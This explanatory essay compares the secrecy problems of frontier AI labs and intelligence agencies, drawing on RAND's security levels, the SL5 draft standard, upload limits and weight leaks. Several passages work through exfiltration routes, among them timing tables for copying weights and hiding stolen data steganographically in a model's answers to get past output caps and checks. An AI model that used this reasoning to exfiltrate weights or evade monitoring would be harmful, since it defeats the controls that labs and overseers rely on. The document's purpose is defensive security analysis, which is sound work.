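# Whether AI labs face an easier or harder secrecy problem than intelligence agencies

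## What is being compared, and what "easier" means

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Intelligence agencies, such as the American CIA and National Security Agency (NSA), collect other countries' secrets and guard their own. Both hold things that a foreign state would spend heavily to steal. The labs worry most about theft of the finished model, since a thief who copies it can run it without the developer's safeguards and without paying for its training. A War on the Rocks (2025) commentary notes that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has called Chinese industrial espionage a primary concern for the leading labs.

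The record of intelligence agencies gives some reason for pessimism about whether a company can protect a model. Agencies have large budgets, legal powers that no company has and long practice against hostile services, and they have still lost important secrets to spies, hackers and their own staff. Their record shows how a lab would fare against the same attackers only if the two tasks are similar enough, and they differ in the form of the secret, who holds it, how long it must stay secret and what powers are available to protect it.

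### What the two sides protect

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that make it work. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server", and for the most capable models that file runs to terabytes. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, a thief who has the file needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that developers fix before training begins. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Stealing the weights avoids the cost of training, which was reported to be $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

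Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that developers use to build or improve models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the report on weights, counts methods for training a model, improving it afterwards, and running it more cheaply or to better effect as such insights. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that learned this method before it was published would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every model it trained from then on. It would also have needed the computers, data and engineers to use the method, whereas stolen weights work almost at once.

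Intelligence agencies have more kinds of secrets than labs do, including the identities of informants, methods of intercepting messages, reports on what the agency knows, and software for breaking into computers. The Intercept's *CIA's New Digital Innovation Division Can't Seem to Keep Its Own Secrets* (2017) covered the Vault 7 leak, in which the CIA lost a collection of such software. A hacking tool has more in common with a lab's code than with an informant's name. A lab could therefore have an easier time keeping its secrets than one branch of the CIA and a harder time than another, so any comparison needs to be with a specific kind of agency secret.

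Agencies also have a settled system for deciding who sees what. A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may see classified information. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the American process, in which investigators check criminal and financial records, may interview friends and relatives, and may require a polygraph test. This can take months or even years. A clearance only makes a person eligible. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person sees a particular secret only if their work requires it. A compartment limits access to the people on a list, whatever clearance anyone else holds. Agencies handle highly classified material in special buildings with armed guards, zones where phones are banned, and air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks.

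A company can adopt need-to-know rules and compartments whenever it likes, though only a government can grant a clearance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce informal need-to-know at the second level of their own five-level scale for insights, formal compartments at the third, and cleared staff "or an equivalent verification process" only at the fifth.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

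It means little to call a secret safe without naming the attacker. RAND's 2024 report supplies a vocabulary for this. Its authors interviewed 32 experts: six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. (An insider is a person with legitimate access who takes or leaks a secret, by choice, under pressure or by carelessness.)

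The team drew on interviews and published literature to identify 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and exposed passwords to bribery, job candidates planted by a foreign service, and military takeover of the site. The team included a route if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the route was nascent but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that are not public.

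The report then sorts attackers into five operational capacity (OC) classes, OC1 to OC5, by the rough upper limit of their resources. It also sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the attacker class with the same number.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
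| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders, who have fewer resources but real access | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, with state resources | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
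| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, with state infrastructure built up over decades | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

RAND describes the people in an OC5 operation, the top class, as having expertise years ahead of anything public, legal cover, and the ability to intercept communications networks. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 ones. A lab therefore faces an OC5 operation only when a state counts its model among its very few highest priorities, which is the case the pessimists have in mind.

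To connect attacks with defences, the experts scored how likely a single operation of each class would be to carry out each attack, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A countermeasure is introduced at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the strongest state might have more than an 80 percent chance, according to RAND's press release on the study (2024).

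The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic protections, plus whatever specific defence the attack has to overcome. They also count an attack as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain. So 80 percent is not the chance that a state steals a well-defended model. The experts agreed far less about strong attackers than about weak ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

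RAND claims only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. In 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. SL5's many requirements include protection equivalent to what the US government demands for its own Top Secret compartmented information, so the most demanding blueprint for a lab includes the regime that agencies already use.

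### The argument from agency failure

RAND cites breaches at several US intelligence agencies, as well as at Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme, as evidence that organisations can invest heavily in security and still suffer severe losses. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage half-jokingly uses the name "security doomers" for people who go further and think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He considers their view reasonable because an attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once.

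The version that rests on the agencies has four steps:

1. Intelligence agencies are among the best-equipped defenders of secrets.
2. They have nevertheless lost important secrets.
3. A lab's problem is at least as hard as an agency's.
4. So the labs cannot expect to keep their most capable models from a determined state.

The claim about equipment has decent support. Documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA show that for 2013 the CIA requested $685.4 million for computer network operations and the NSA requested $1 billion, figures that Krebs on Security (2017) repeated. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that the Defense Department's budget request for fiscal 2025 included $14.5 billion for cyberspace activities. These sums somewhat overstate spending on protecting networks, because such budget headings also pay for breaking into other people's.

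An agency can also have the means to protect its secrets and fail to use them. In its internal review of the Vault 7 loss, which the news site Security Affairs quotes, the CIA conceded that it had "moved too slowly" to install safeguards it knew it needed. A loss like that is weak evidence about how well the safeguards work once installed. A pessimist can fairly answer that neglect is part of the record too, and that a company racing its competitors will probably neglect more.

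Nobody seriously disputes that agencies have lost important secrets, although the public record is a skewed sample of what they have lost and kept. The dispute is mainly about the third step, the claim that a lab's problem is at least as hard as an agency's. If that claim is false, the agencies' failures don't show that labs will fail, though labs might still fail for other reasons.

In his reply to the doomers, Brundage rejects their conclusion for model weights but largely accepts it for algorithmic secrets, which is a good reason to treat the two separately from the start. He argues that weights make a very large file, and that almost all uses of a model, even by the lab's own researchers, do not require direct access to the file. Good hardware and software could therefore let people use the model while making the file very hard to remove. But a person can remember an algorithmic secret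 and pass it on in a sentence or two, so he suspects that protecting a large fraction of these secrets would cost too much.

### Three meanings of "easier"

People who disagree about the third step are often answering different questions, because "easier" has at least three meanings.

Secrecy can be easier because of the secret itself. In this sense, the defender with the easier task is the one whose secret would be harder to steal if both had the same money, skill and legal powers. The secret's size matters, as do the number of people who must handle it and how often they must use it.

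"Easier" can also mean easier with the means each side has today. In this sense, the labs' actual habits matter, and outside accounts of them are unflattering. *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, discusses a "grad student lab" security culture inside companies that are racing to ship products.

"Easier" can also mean easier with the best means each side could obtain, given time, money and government help. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of around 40 people, works on this version of the problem. One of its leaders said in the talk *Security* (2025) that its mission was to give American labs the option of deploying SL5 within three years. RAND's phrase "currently not possible" is compatible with that aim, because RAND's SL5 list excludes any measure that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown.

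The three can differ for the same pair of secrets. For example, the weights of a trillion-parameter model, which Brundage estimates at a few terabytes, are by nature easier to protect from a thief with brief access than a one-page list of an agency's informants in a hostile country. A thief can steal the list by reading it for a minute, but one who reaches the model's server for a minute still has to move terabytes past the defenders.

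With today's means, the agency probably still has the easier task. It can keep the list in a guarded building, off every network, and show it to a few cleared officers, while the lab runs its weights on machines that answer requests from the internet. If both had the best means they could get, the agency would gain little, because it already has most of them. The lab would gain isolated storage, special hardware and stricter vetting, and the size of its file would become an advantage again, so it might well have the easier task.

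That "might" depends heavily on whether the lab must keep serving customers. RAND treats constant online availability as a limit on how far a lab can isolate a model, "at least in the commercial context". A lab that used a model only internally would face a different problem. The need to serve the public therefore comes partly from the nature of the secret and partly from a business decision that a lab or a government could change.

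Which meaning matters depends on the decision. An official judging whether a lab can safely hold a dangerous model next month needs to know about today's means, and the model file's large size offers little protection if nobody has limited how fast data can leave the building. An official deciding whether to pay for better protection needs to know about the best obtainable means, and lax habits in 2026 are weak evidence of what is obtainable. Pessimists tend to treat present weaknesses as permanent, while optimists tend to treat protections that good engineering could provide as if they were already in place.

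### The terms of a fair comparison

A comparison between labs and agencies can be unintentionally biased unless both are judged against the same attacker. On RAND's scale, an agency that loses files to a lone employee has failed against OC3, and one that loses them to a hostile service's top-priority operation has failed against OC5. It would be wrong to compare a lab's prospects against criminals with an agency's record against the Russian state. Matching the attackers does not always make the defender's prospects look better. If agencies with every legal power have lost secrets to single insiders, that is a worse sign for SL3 than a loss to a thousand specialists would be for SL5.

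The comparison should also cover the same length of time for both. Suppose a defender has a 5 percent chance of losing a given secret in any one year, and that the years are independent. The chance of at least one loss over *n* years is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 14 percent over three years and 79 percent over thirty. An agency that has to protect an informant's name for thirty years can therefore look much worse than a lab that has to protect a model for three, even if each defends equally well in any given year. How long secrets need to last is a real difference between agencies and labs, and the comparison should account for it explicitly rather than by setting decades of agency losses against a few years of lab history.

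Changing the definition of loss partway through the comparison probably causes the most error. Under a strict definition, any sensitive fact that reaches an outsider counts as a loss. Every large agency has failed that test many times, and so has every lab whose researchers talk to friends at other companies. Both do much better under a lenient definition, which counts only a complete copy of a particular secret. The argument from agency failure is weakest when it uses agency leaks as evidence that a state will get a lab's whole model, because an agency can lose thousands of documents and still keep the one it cares about most.

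A lab has failed to protect a model's weights as soon as an attacker gets one complete, usable copy while the model is still worth stealing. There is no such clear threshold for algorithmic insights. A rival may learn half of a training method, or only that a certain approach works, and how much it must learn before the secret counts as lost is a matter of judgement.

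## One large file compared with many documents

People can use a model without seeing its weights, but an intelligence report is useful only if somebody reads it. Permission to use the secret in a report is therefore almost the same as the ability to take it. A report on a foreign missile programme passes from the officer who gathered the information to analysts, and then to the officials who act on it. Each of them knows its contents and could repeat them years later without having copied a page.

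Staff and customers can use a model without reading its weights, by sending it text and reading its answers. An engineer who opened the weights file would see a very long run of numbers, learn nothing from it and remember almost none of it. Writing out a trillion parameters by hand, at one per second, would take about 32,000 years. Brundage puts the time at hundreds of thousands of years, which at that rate would fit a model of six trillion parameters or more.

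RAND relies on this difference when it calls weights "a more tractable point of intervention" than a model's other components. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and many people need to know it, including those trying to improve it or make the model cheaper to run. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the lab never had sole control of it. The weights are the lab's own product, few people need to read them, and their size makes copying easier to notice or prevent.

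A lab can also keep the file in very few places. RAND's SL2 confines weights to servers, so no laptop holds a copy, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that this removes whole categories of attack on employees' devices. They doubt that a lab could isolate its algorithmic insights so completely. At SL3, the lab stores the weights in a few centrally managed locations, and making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. An agency can lock a report in a vault too, but the people who read it leave knowing what it says.

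Some agencies' collections of records are more like model weights than like individual reports. The US Office of Personnel Management held millions of applications for security clearances, and its officials presumably never needed to read more than a few at once. Chinese hackers stole them anyway, as Brundage acknowledges. Officials' limited needs make such a collection easier to protect only if the system prevents anyone from reading all of it.

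RAND's SL3 describes several ways to do this for weights. Staff might access them only through functions that the security team has approved, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer. These functions need careful design. One that returned a single weight on request would look harmless, but a thief could call it a trillion times to copy the whole model. Alternatively, researchers could run any code on a server that can send data out only slowly, or work freely on an isolated network in a room with strict controls on electronic devices.

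Many of the tools researchers use to debug a model, or to study how it arrives at its answers, read the weights directly, so they fit none of these arrangements. The claim that almost nobody needs to read the file is therefore less true of researchers than of the people who sell the model. A lab that adopted SL3 would have to rebuild some of its tools or send some of its researchers into the isolated room.

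### How long the file takes to copy

A trillion parameters at one byte each make a file of 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send it over a network is

t = (N × b) / r

where *N* is the number of parameters, *b* the number of bits that store each one, and *r* the speed of the connection in bits per second. At 1 gigabit per second, which is trivial for a data centre, the terabyte takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days.

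A thief could manage with less than the full file. RAND advises defenders to assume that an attacker will copy only 4 bits of each weight, because models still perform decently at that precision. Many large models also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the model work on any given word, and RAND thinks a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these two reductions would shrink a one-terabyte file to 125 gigabytes. RAND expects thieves to find other ways to shrink the file, and recommends planning for an effective size of at most a tenth of the real one.

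| Outbound speed | Whole model, 1 byte per parameter (1 TB) | Whole model at 4 bits (500 GB) | A quarter of the model at 4 bits (125 GB) | A 100-page text report (300 KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes | Instant |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours | A quarter of a second |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 116 days | 24 seconds |
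| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 143 years | 36 years | 45 minutes |

The slowest speed in the table is RAND's example of a limit for a server on which researchers run their own code. At that speed, stealing even a quarter of the model would take decades, while stealing the report would take less than an hour. An agency can't protect its documents this way, because any connection fast enough for analysts to work over is also fast enough for someone to steal the most important documents.

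Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* makes the same contrast with dissidents' emails and source code, and adds that a cap on total uploads might protect the weights even after an attacker had taken complete control of the servers that run the model. Most defences try to keep attackers out of those servers, which is hard. A cap on the data sent through the cable leading out of the building is much simpler to enforce. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, outbound limits are already among the security measures that Anthropic adopted in 2025 under its ASL-3 standard. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work and whether a lab could serve customers under them.

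A slower connection gives the lab's security team longer to notice a theft, which helps only if somebody is watching. Suppose the team has a 20 percent chance of spotting the transfer on any given day. A thief who needs 2.2 hours then has a 98 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, while one who needs nine days has about a 13 percent chance. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, so a lab cannot assume that it would notice within the week. The lab could instead cap outbound traffic so tightly that the model would be out of date before the thief finished. To stretch the 125-gigabyte theft over three years, it would have to hold all outbound traffic to about 11 kilobits per second.

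The number of people with an allowance matters too. RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out 1 gigabyte a month and strictly limiting the number of accounts, for example to 50. One dishonest researcher would then need more than ten years to remove 125 gigabytes, while an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need two and a half months.

A cap on network transfers also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a memory card, which can hold a terabyte and fit under a fingernail. Insiders have carried terabytes out of both the CIA and the NSA. Large amounts of data can also leak by accident. RAND's catalogue of real incidents includes a 2023 case in which AI researchers at Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, 38 times the size of the model in the table. Size gives the lab an advantage over an agency only when the lab limits every route out, including what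 people carry, and monitors what leaves.

### Brundage's case for protecting weights

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, Miles Brundage wrote the fullest argument that this is achievable. The AI Policy Podcast's *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf* (2025) describes him as OpenAI's former head of policy research. He concedes that AI companies depend on a complicated mix of outside software and hardware, and that the measures labs think they can afford will not stop the most sophisticated states. But he argues that society sometimes needs to protect a model very well, and that the weights are the right part to protect.

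The main technical idea is to combine the file's size with limited access, so that useful traffic gets through but the weights do not. Brundage grants that this is far from trivial, but says he has yet to see an argument that it is impossible. He adds that most damaging attacks exploit a software flaw or trick a person, and rarely involve breaking into a deep vault. He wants to make stealing weights more like breaking into the vault, which is harder.

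In the data centre he imagines, no weights leave without approval from several people. Hardware and software at both ends of every cable let through only certain kinds of data, up to a daily limit, and anything unusual triggers a review. Guards protect the site, nobody approaches the chips unobserved, and well-funded teams repeatedly try to break in. The lab can tighten or loosen these controls depending on how sensitive the model is.

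Even if some weights are not worth protecting, others will be, such as those of a model trained on very sensitive data. In early 2025 many people concluded from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model took an approach similar to that of OpenAI's o1, that weights were hardly worth protecting because a competitor could build a similar model cheaply. Brundage answers that DeepSeek's total costs were well above the few million dollars that people quoted, and that the next models would cost far more to match. He also doubts that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, always gives a thief what the weights would.

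He wants governments and companies to share the cost. One of his two priorities is confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted except inside a sealed area that outsiders cannot inspect. He says the available versions could not handle a full-size model in production and had not been tested enough against serious attackers. The other priority is a set of free, well-documented designs for giving people access to a model without exposing its weights. Both proposals suggest that much of the technology needed to protect weights did not yet exist in 2025.

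Brundage's test of success is whether stealing the weights costs much more than recreating them. This is a sensible target against a rival that could train its own model. But a state that lacks the chips to train an equivalent cannot recreate the weights in the short run, however much it spends, so it may be willing to pay far more than the training bill to steal them. The cost of an attack is also hard to estimate from outside. RAND points out that a state that has already built its hacking tools and networks pays only the extra cost of using them again, which is much less than the cost of building them.

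### Root keys and nuclear weapons

Brundage offers two precedents to show that strong security is possible in practice. One is the private keys of root certificate authorities, the organisations at the top of the system web browsers use to check that a site is genuine. A root key is a secret number, and anyone who stole one could impersonate websites on a huge scale. Brundage says that misusing such keys could be worth billions of dollars, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them.

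The comparison works well on the point that matters most to his argument, which is that nobody needs to read a root key to benefit from it. Its owner can keep it inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key to sign things and never releases it. RAND draws on the same precedent for SL5, proposing a similar device that would hold an AI model's weights, run the model and have no way to send the weights out. RAND considers this far more robust than the other approaches in its report.

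But a root key is at most a few thousand bits long. It fits in a small device that can stay switched off for most of the year, because lesser keys handle everyday signing. A terabyte of weights is roughly two billion times larger and has to sit in the working memory of many chips, which use it to answer every question. RAND accepts that an equivalent device for weights still needs development. If a thief takes a root key, browser makers can stop trusting it and the owner can create a new one, but stolen weights keep working. The precedent therefore supports the design of a sealed device, but leaves open whether anyone can build one large and fast enough for a frontier model.

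Brundage's other precedent is nuclear weapons. Terrorists want them, but no terrorist has used one to destroy San Francisco or New York. He credits heavy investment in guarding the weapons, which has made stealing a bomb less promising than building one. He argues that going unused doesn't make warheads easy to guard, because deterrence requires them to be available at any moment. States have spent billions of dollars and, by his estimate, hundreds of thousands of person-years making them both safe and ready.

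The nuclear record is good evidence that a determined government can guard a few sites for a long time, but it is much weaker evidence about guarding something that can be copied and is in constant use. A warhead on alert can sit behind a fence for decades without anything passing in or out, while a model on sale sends out data every second through a channel that a thief might exploit. A stolen warhead would also be missed, whereas a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, and the lab may never know. In this respect weights are more like the design of a bomb than the bomb itself, and Soviet spies did obtain the design of the American plutonium bomb in the 1940s.

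### What a single theft costs

Weights are easy to guard because they are one large file, but this also concentrates the risk. Suppose an agency has 1,000 equally valuable documents and loses 50 of them, while a lab has a 5 percent chance of losing its only important model. The expected loss is 5 percent of the total value in both cases, but the agency still has 950 secrets, while the lab has lost either nothing or everything. If the model is dangerous enough that one theft would be a catastrophe, the lab needs a much lower chance of failure than an agency that can tolerate small, steady losses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so a thief may gain more than the model.

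One insider at an intelligence agency can take thousands of files at once, and a single list of informants can matter more than all the other files. Still, most document thefts leave a large part of the agency's secrets unexposed.

Keeping the secret in one large file can also help the defender. RAND is unsure whether as little as 1 percent of a model's weights would be any use to a thief. A lab that cuts off a transfer at that stage may have lost nothing of value, while a spy arrested after copying 1 percent of an agency's documents has still read them. The lab has this advantage only if it can detect and stop a theft in progress. If it finds out a month later, it is worse off than most agencies would be.

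A lab that learns its model has been stolen can do little about it. It can't switch off a copy running on somebody else's computers, so it can only train a better model and wait for the stolen one to become less important. An intelligence agency that learns of a loss can sometimes change a code, bring an officer home or abandon an operation, although it can't undo the exposure of an informant the other side has already arrested.

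### Copies in many places

Calling a lab's weights "one file" is slightly misleading, because a company with many customers runs the same model on many machines, often in several data centres. RAND lists five settings in which a lab may have to protect weights: training, research, the company's own use, public access over the internet, and installation on another organisation's premises. Each may need its own copy, and a thief has to steal only the worst-guarded one. If 20 sites each had an independent 1 percent chance of having their copy stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18 percent.

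This weakens the case for centralisation but doesn't defeat it. A lab can know where its 20 copies are and protect them all equally, while an agency can't do the same for everything its staff have read. But stray copies are a common cause of real breaches, and RAND's SL2 still allows untracked copies inside a company's network if the company regularly searches for them. Researchers don't lose the ability to make such copies until SL3.

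Two developers lost control of model weights after sharing them outside the company. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access, and within two weeks somebody had posted the weights publicly online. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up 130 gigabytes and can be transferred over a gigabit connection in about 17 minutes. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The leaked copy had been compressed, a reduction in size that RAND tells defenders to expect. RAND cites the two incidents as evidence that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly.

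Both developers had already given the file to people whose computers they did not control, so neither leak required a hostile state or even a break-in. The leaks are therefore poor evidence about whether a few guarded servers could protect weights from a top-priority state operation. They are better evidence about RAND's fifth setting, in which a customer runs the model on its own premises. A lab that agrees to this gives up most of the benefit of having one large file, because it no longer controls the cables, the doors or the staff.

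## Serving a model to customers while keeping it secret

Most customers never receive the model's weights, but the lab has to keep them loaded in its chips' working memory to answer requests at any hour. If each chip had 100 gigabytes of memory, each copy of a one-terabyte model would need at least ten chips, and a service with 10,000 chips could hold up to 1,000 copies at once. Labs often rent these chips from cloud companies, so some copies are in buildings that other firms own and staff.

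Encryption protects a model's weights on disk, but the chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, points out that this makes the chip's computing cores an attractive target for physical attack. Confidential computing, which Brundage wants governments and companies to fund, should eventually reduce this exposure, but in early 2026 it still fell short. The draft notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's ordinary processor to keep other software out of their memory, and that the security claims for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. Existing designs also can't stop an intruder from combining individually permitted operations to send data out.

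### Finished reports and live answers

An intelligence agency also serves people who never see its most closely guarded secrets. Officials read a finished report on a foreign missile programme, while the agency withholds its "sources and methods", such as the informant's name or how it intercepted a message. Officials can use the report without these details, much as customers can use a model's answers without its weights.

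A model's answers and an intelligence report can both reveal something about what produced them. If only three people knew a fact in a report, an adversary who reads it can narrow the search for the source to those three. During the Second World War, British codebreakers presented some early reports based on decrypted German messages as coming from an invented spy, so that a leak would not reveal that Britain had broken the cipher.

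The parallel is weaker in how the output reaches the reader. An agency can cut every connection between the reader and the source once it has written a report, whereas a lab has to keep strangers connected to the machine that holds the secret, because the model computes each answer on request. An agency's officer can also delete a sentence that would expose an informant, but a lab has to rely on automatic filters because nobody could read all its model's answers.

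Agencies and labs differ even more in who reads their output. An agency knows its readers by name, has investigated them and can have them prosecuted. Anyone with an email address and a means of payment can usually become a lab's customer, including a foreign intelligence officer. Unlike a hostile intelligence service facing an agency's analysts, a customer can submit millions of questions, and can design them to exploit a flaw in the software or draw out a particular kind of answer.

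This gives the agency an advantage that would remain even if the lab had the same budget and legal powers. A lab could get some of that advantage by choosing its customers. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company released it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to make it generally available. Those partners are more like an agency's cleared readers than the public is, but they still send the model questions and receive live answers.

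### How much an outbound limit can help

A limit on outbound data protects a model's weights well when the weights file is much larger than the traffic the lab needs to let out. A popular service may send out too much traffic to meet this condition. The figures below are for hypothetical sites. They show how long each site's permitted output would take to equal the size of the model, assuming a one-terabyte model and about 4 bytes of text per token.

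| Site | Data leaving each day | Time to equal the whole file (1 TB) | Time to equal a quarter of the model at 4 bits (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service producing 1 trillion tokens a day | 4 TB | 6 hours | 45 minutes |
| Public site producing 10 billion tokens a day | 40 GB | 25 days | 3 days |
| Closed research site with a daily allowance | 1 GB | 1,000 days | 125 days |

The large service sends out four times the size of its own model every day, so any cap on outgoing data high enough to serve customers would also be high enough to let the weights out. Sending each token as a code number instead of as text would roughly halve the traffic, but the service would still send out about twice the model's size each day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limits work only if the model is substantially larger than the output the lab needs, and that other labs need different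 controls.

Dividing the service among 100 sites would reduce each one to 10 billion tokens a day, so a single site would need 25 days to send out a terabyte. But a thief who controlled 25 sites could take a different piece of the file from each and finish in one day.

These times assume that the thief can use all the outgoing traffic, but customers would complain if they received pieces of a weights file instead of answers. A thief who controlled the servers would probably have to hide the data inside normal-looking replies, a technique called steganography, for example by influencing the model's choice between two equally good words. If 1 percent of the large service's output could carry hidden data, the thief could send out 40 gigabytes a day. The whole file would then take 25 days, and the 125-gigabyte version about three.

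The thief also has to receive the replies. According to RAND, top-priority state operations can intercept communications networks, so a state might be able to collect most of the traffic. A thief who could read only the replies sent to his own accounts would get 400 megabytes of hidden data a day if those accounts drew 1 percent of the traffic. At that rate, the whole file would take almost seven years, and the 125-gigabyte version about ten months.

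The lab can reduce the hidden share by checking the model's answers. A model chooses its words partly at random, but the lab can record the random numbers, rerun a sample of the questions on a separate trusted machine, and see whether the same words come out. Small rounding differences between chips prevent a perfect match, so a thief could still hide some data. If such checks cut the hidden share from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, a thief who could read all the traffic would need almost seven years instead of 25 days. At SL5, RAND would also have the model take a constant time to answer, because timing can leak information.

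A public service can therefore still benefit somewhat from the size of its model file, but only if the checks work against an attacker trying to defeat them.

### The network in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem of public traffic in their draft by describing a network for training models and using them inside the lab, with no components that outsiders can reach. They have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own research, whose best model might be worth more for doing research than as a product. The Task Force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so this first version concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

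The outer part of the design is an air-gapped network where staff work and AI models run research experiments. It can include several sites, even in different cities, joined by encrypted links. Each link has two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

This network contains the weight enclaves, the only places where machines can directly use the weights of the most sensitive models. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only programs that the lab has tested and then cryptographically signed. Its machines reject any program without that signature. The lab uses the enclaves for training and for research that requires looking inside a model.

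Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the data going out. The lab sets the cap according to the model's size, so that stealing the model would take too long even if all the monitoring failed. To stay under the cap, the lab does as much of the work as possible inside the enclave. It can discard the model's intermediate reasoning and send out only the answer, or send a brief plan for an experiment to a less capable model outside, which carries it out.

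Anything too big for the cap, such as a copy of the weights for another site, has to travel on encrypted physical media. This could greatly delay a lab that trains one model across several sites, because the sites normally need to exchange updates that can be about as large as the model itself. A hypothetical training run of 100,000 steps, with an exchange after each one, would last 274 years if a courier carried the updates once a day. If each site could work alone for 500 steps between exchanges, the run would need 200 deliveries and finish in under seven months, provided that the model still learned properly.

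Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by courier only as speculation, and concede that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rules. They also don't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in series. They ask readers for evidence on both points. A lab with one very large site could accept the rules fairly easily, but one with chips spread across a continent might have to choose between SL5 and its largest training runs.

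RAND's SL5 has a similar exception for customers. Weights must stay on a completely isolated network "except for production use", and RAND calls for more research into how a lab could meet SL5 while running a public service. Because SL5 also puts security ahead of availability, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. Paying customers would probably not tolerate the resulting outages for long.

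Neither document offers a complete design for a popular public service that could withstand a top-priority state operation. The systems they describe look more like an intelligence agency's, with a closed network, controlled rooms and a known list of users. The draft bases its building rules on the US government's standard for rooms that hold highly classified material.

### Copying a model through its answers

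A rival can also benefit from a public model without access to its weights. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, needs only the answers, and the lab sells those. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distil someone else's model without permission.

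On 10 June 2026 Anthropic made its most detailed accusation up to then, in a letter to the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes the letter, which blames operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. Anthropic says that between 22 April and 5 June they used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, concentrating on software engineering, long tasks, and the reasoning a model needs to act on its own.

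These totals average about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which is no more than a busy customer might send. A lab that checked accounts one at a time could easily miss the campaign.

In September Anthropic published larger figures for an overlapping period, so the two sets should not be added together. *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports more than 151 million exchanges through more than 3,500 accounts between May and July, an average of about 43,000 per account. All the accounts used the same fixed prompt to extract the model's reasoning, which allowed Anthropic to attribute them to a single operation.

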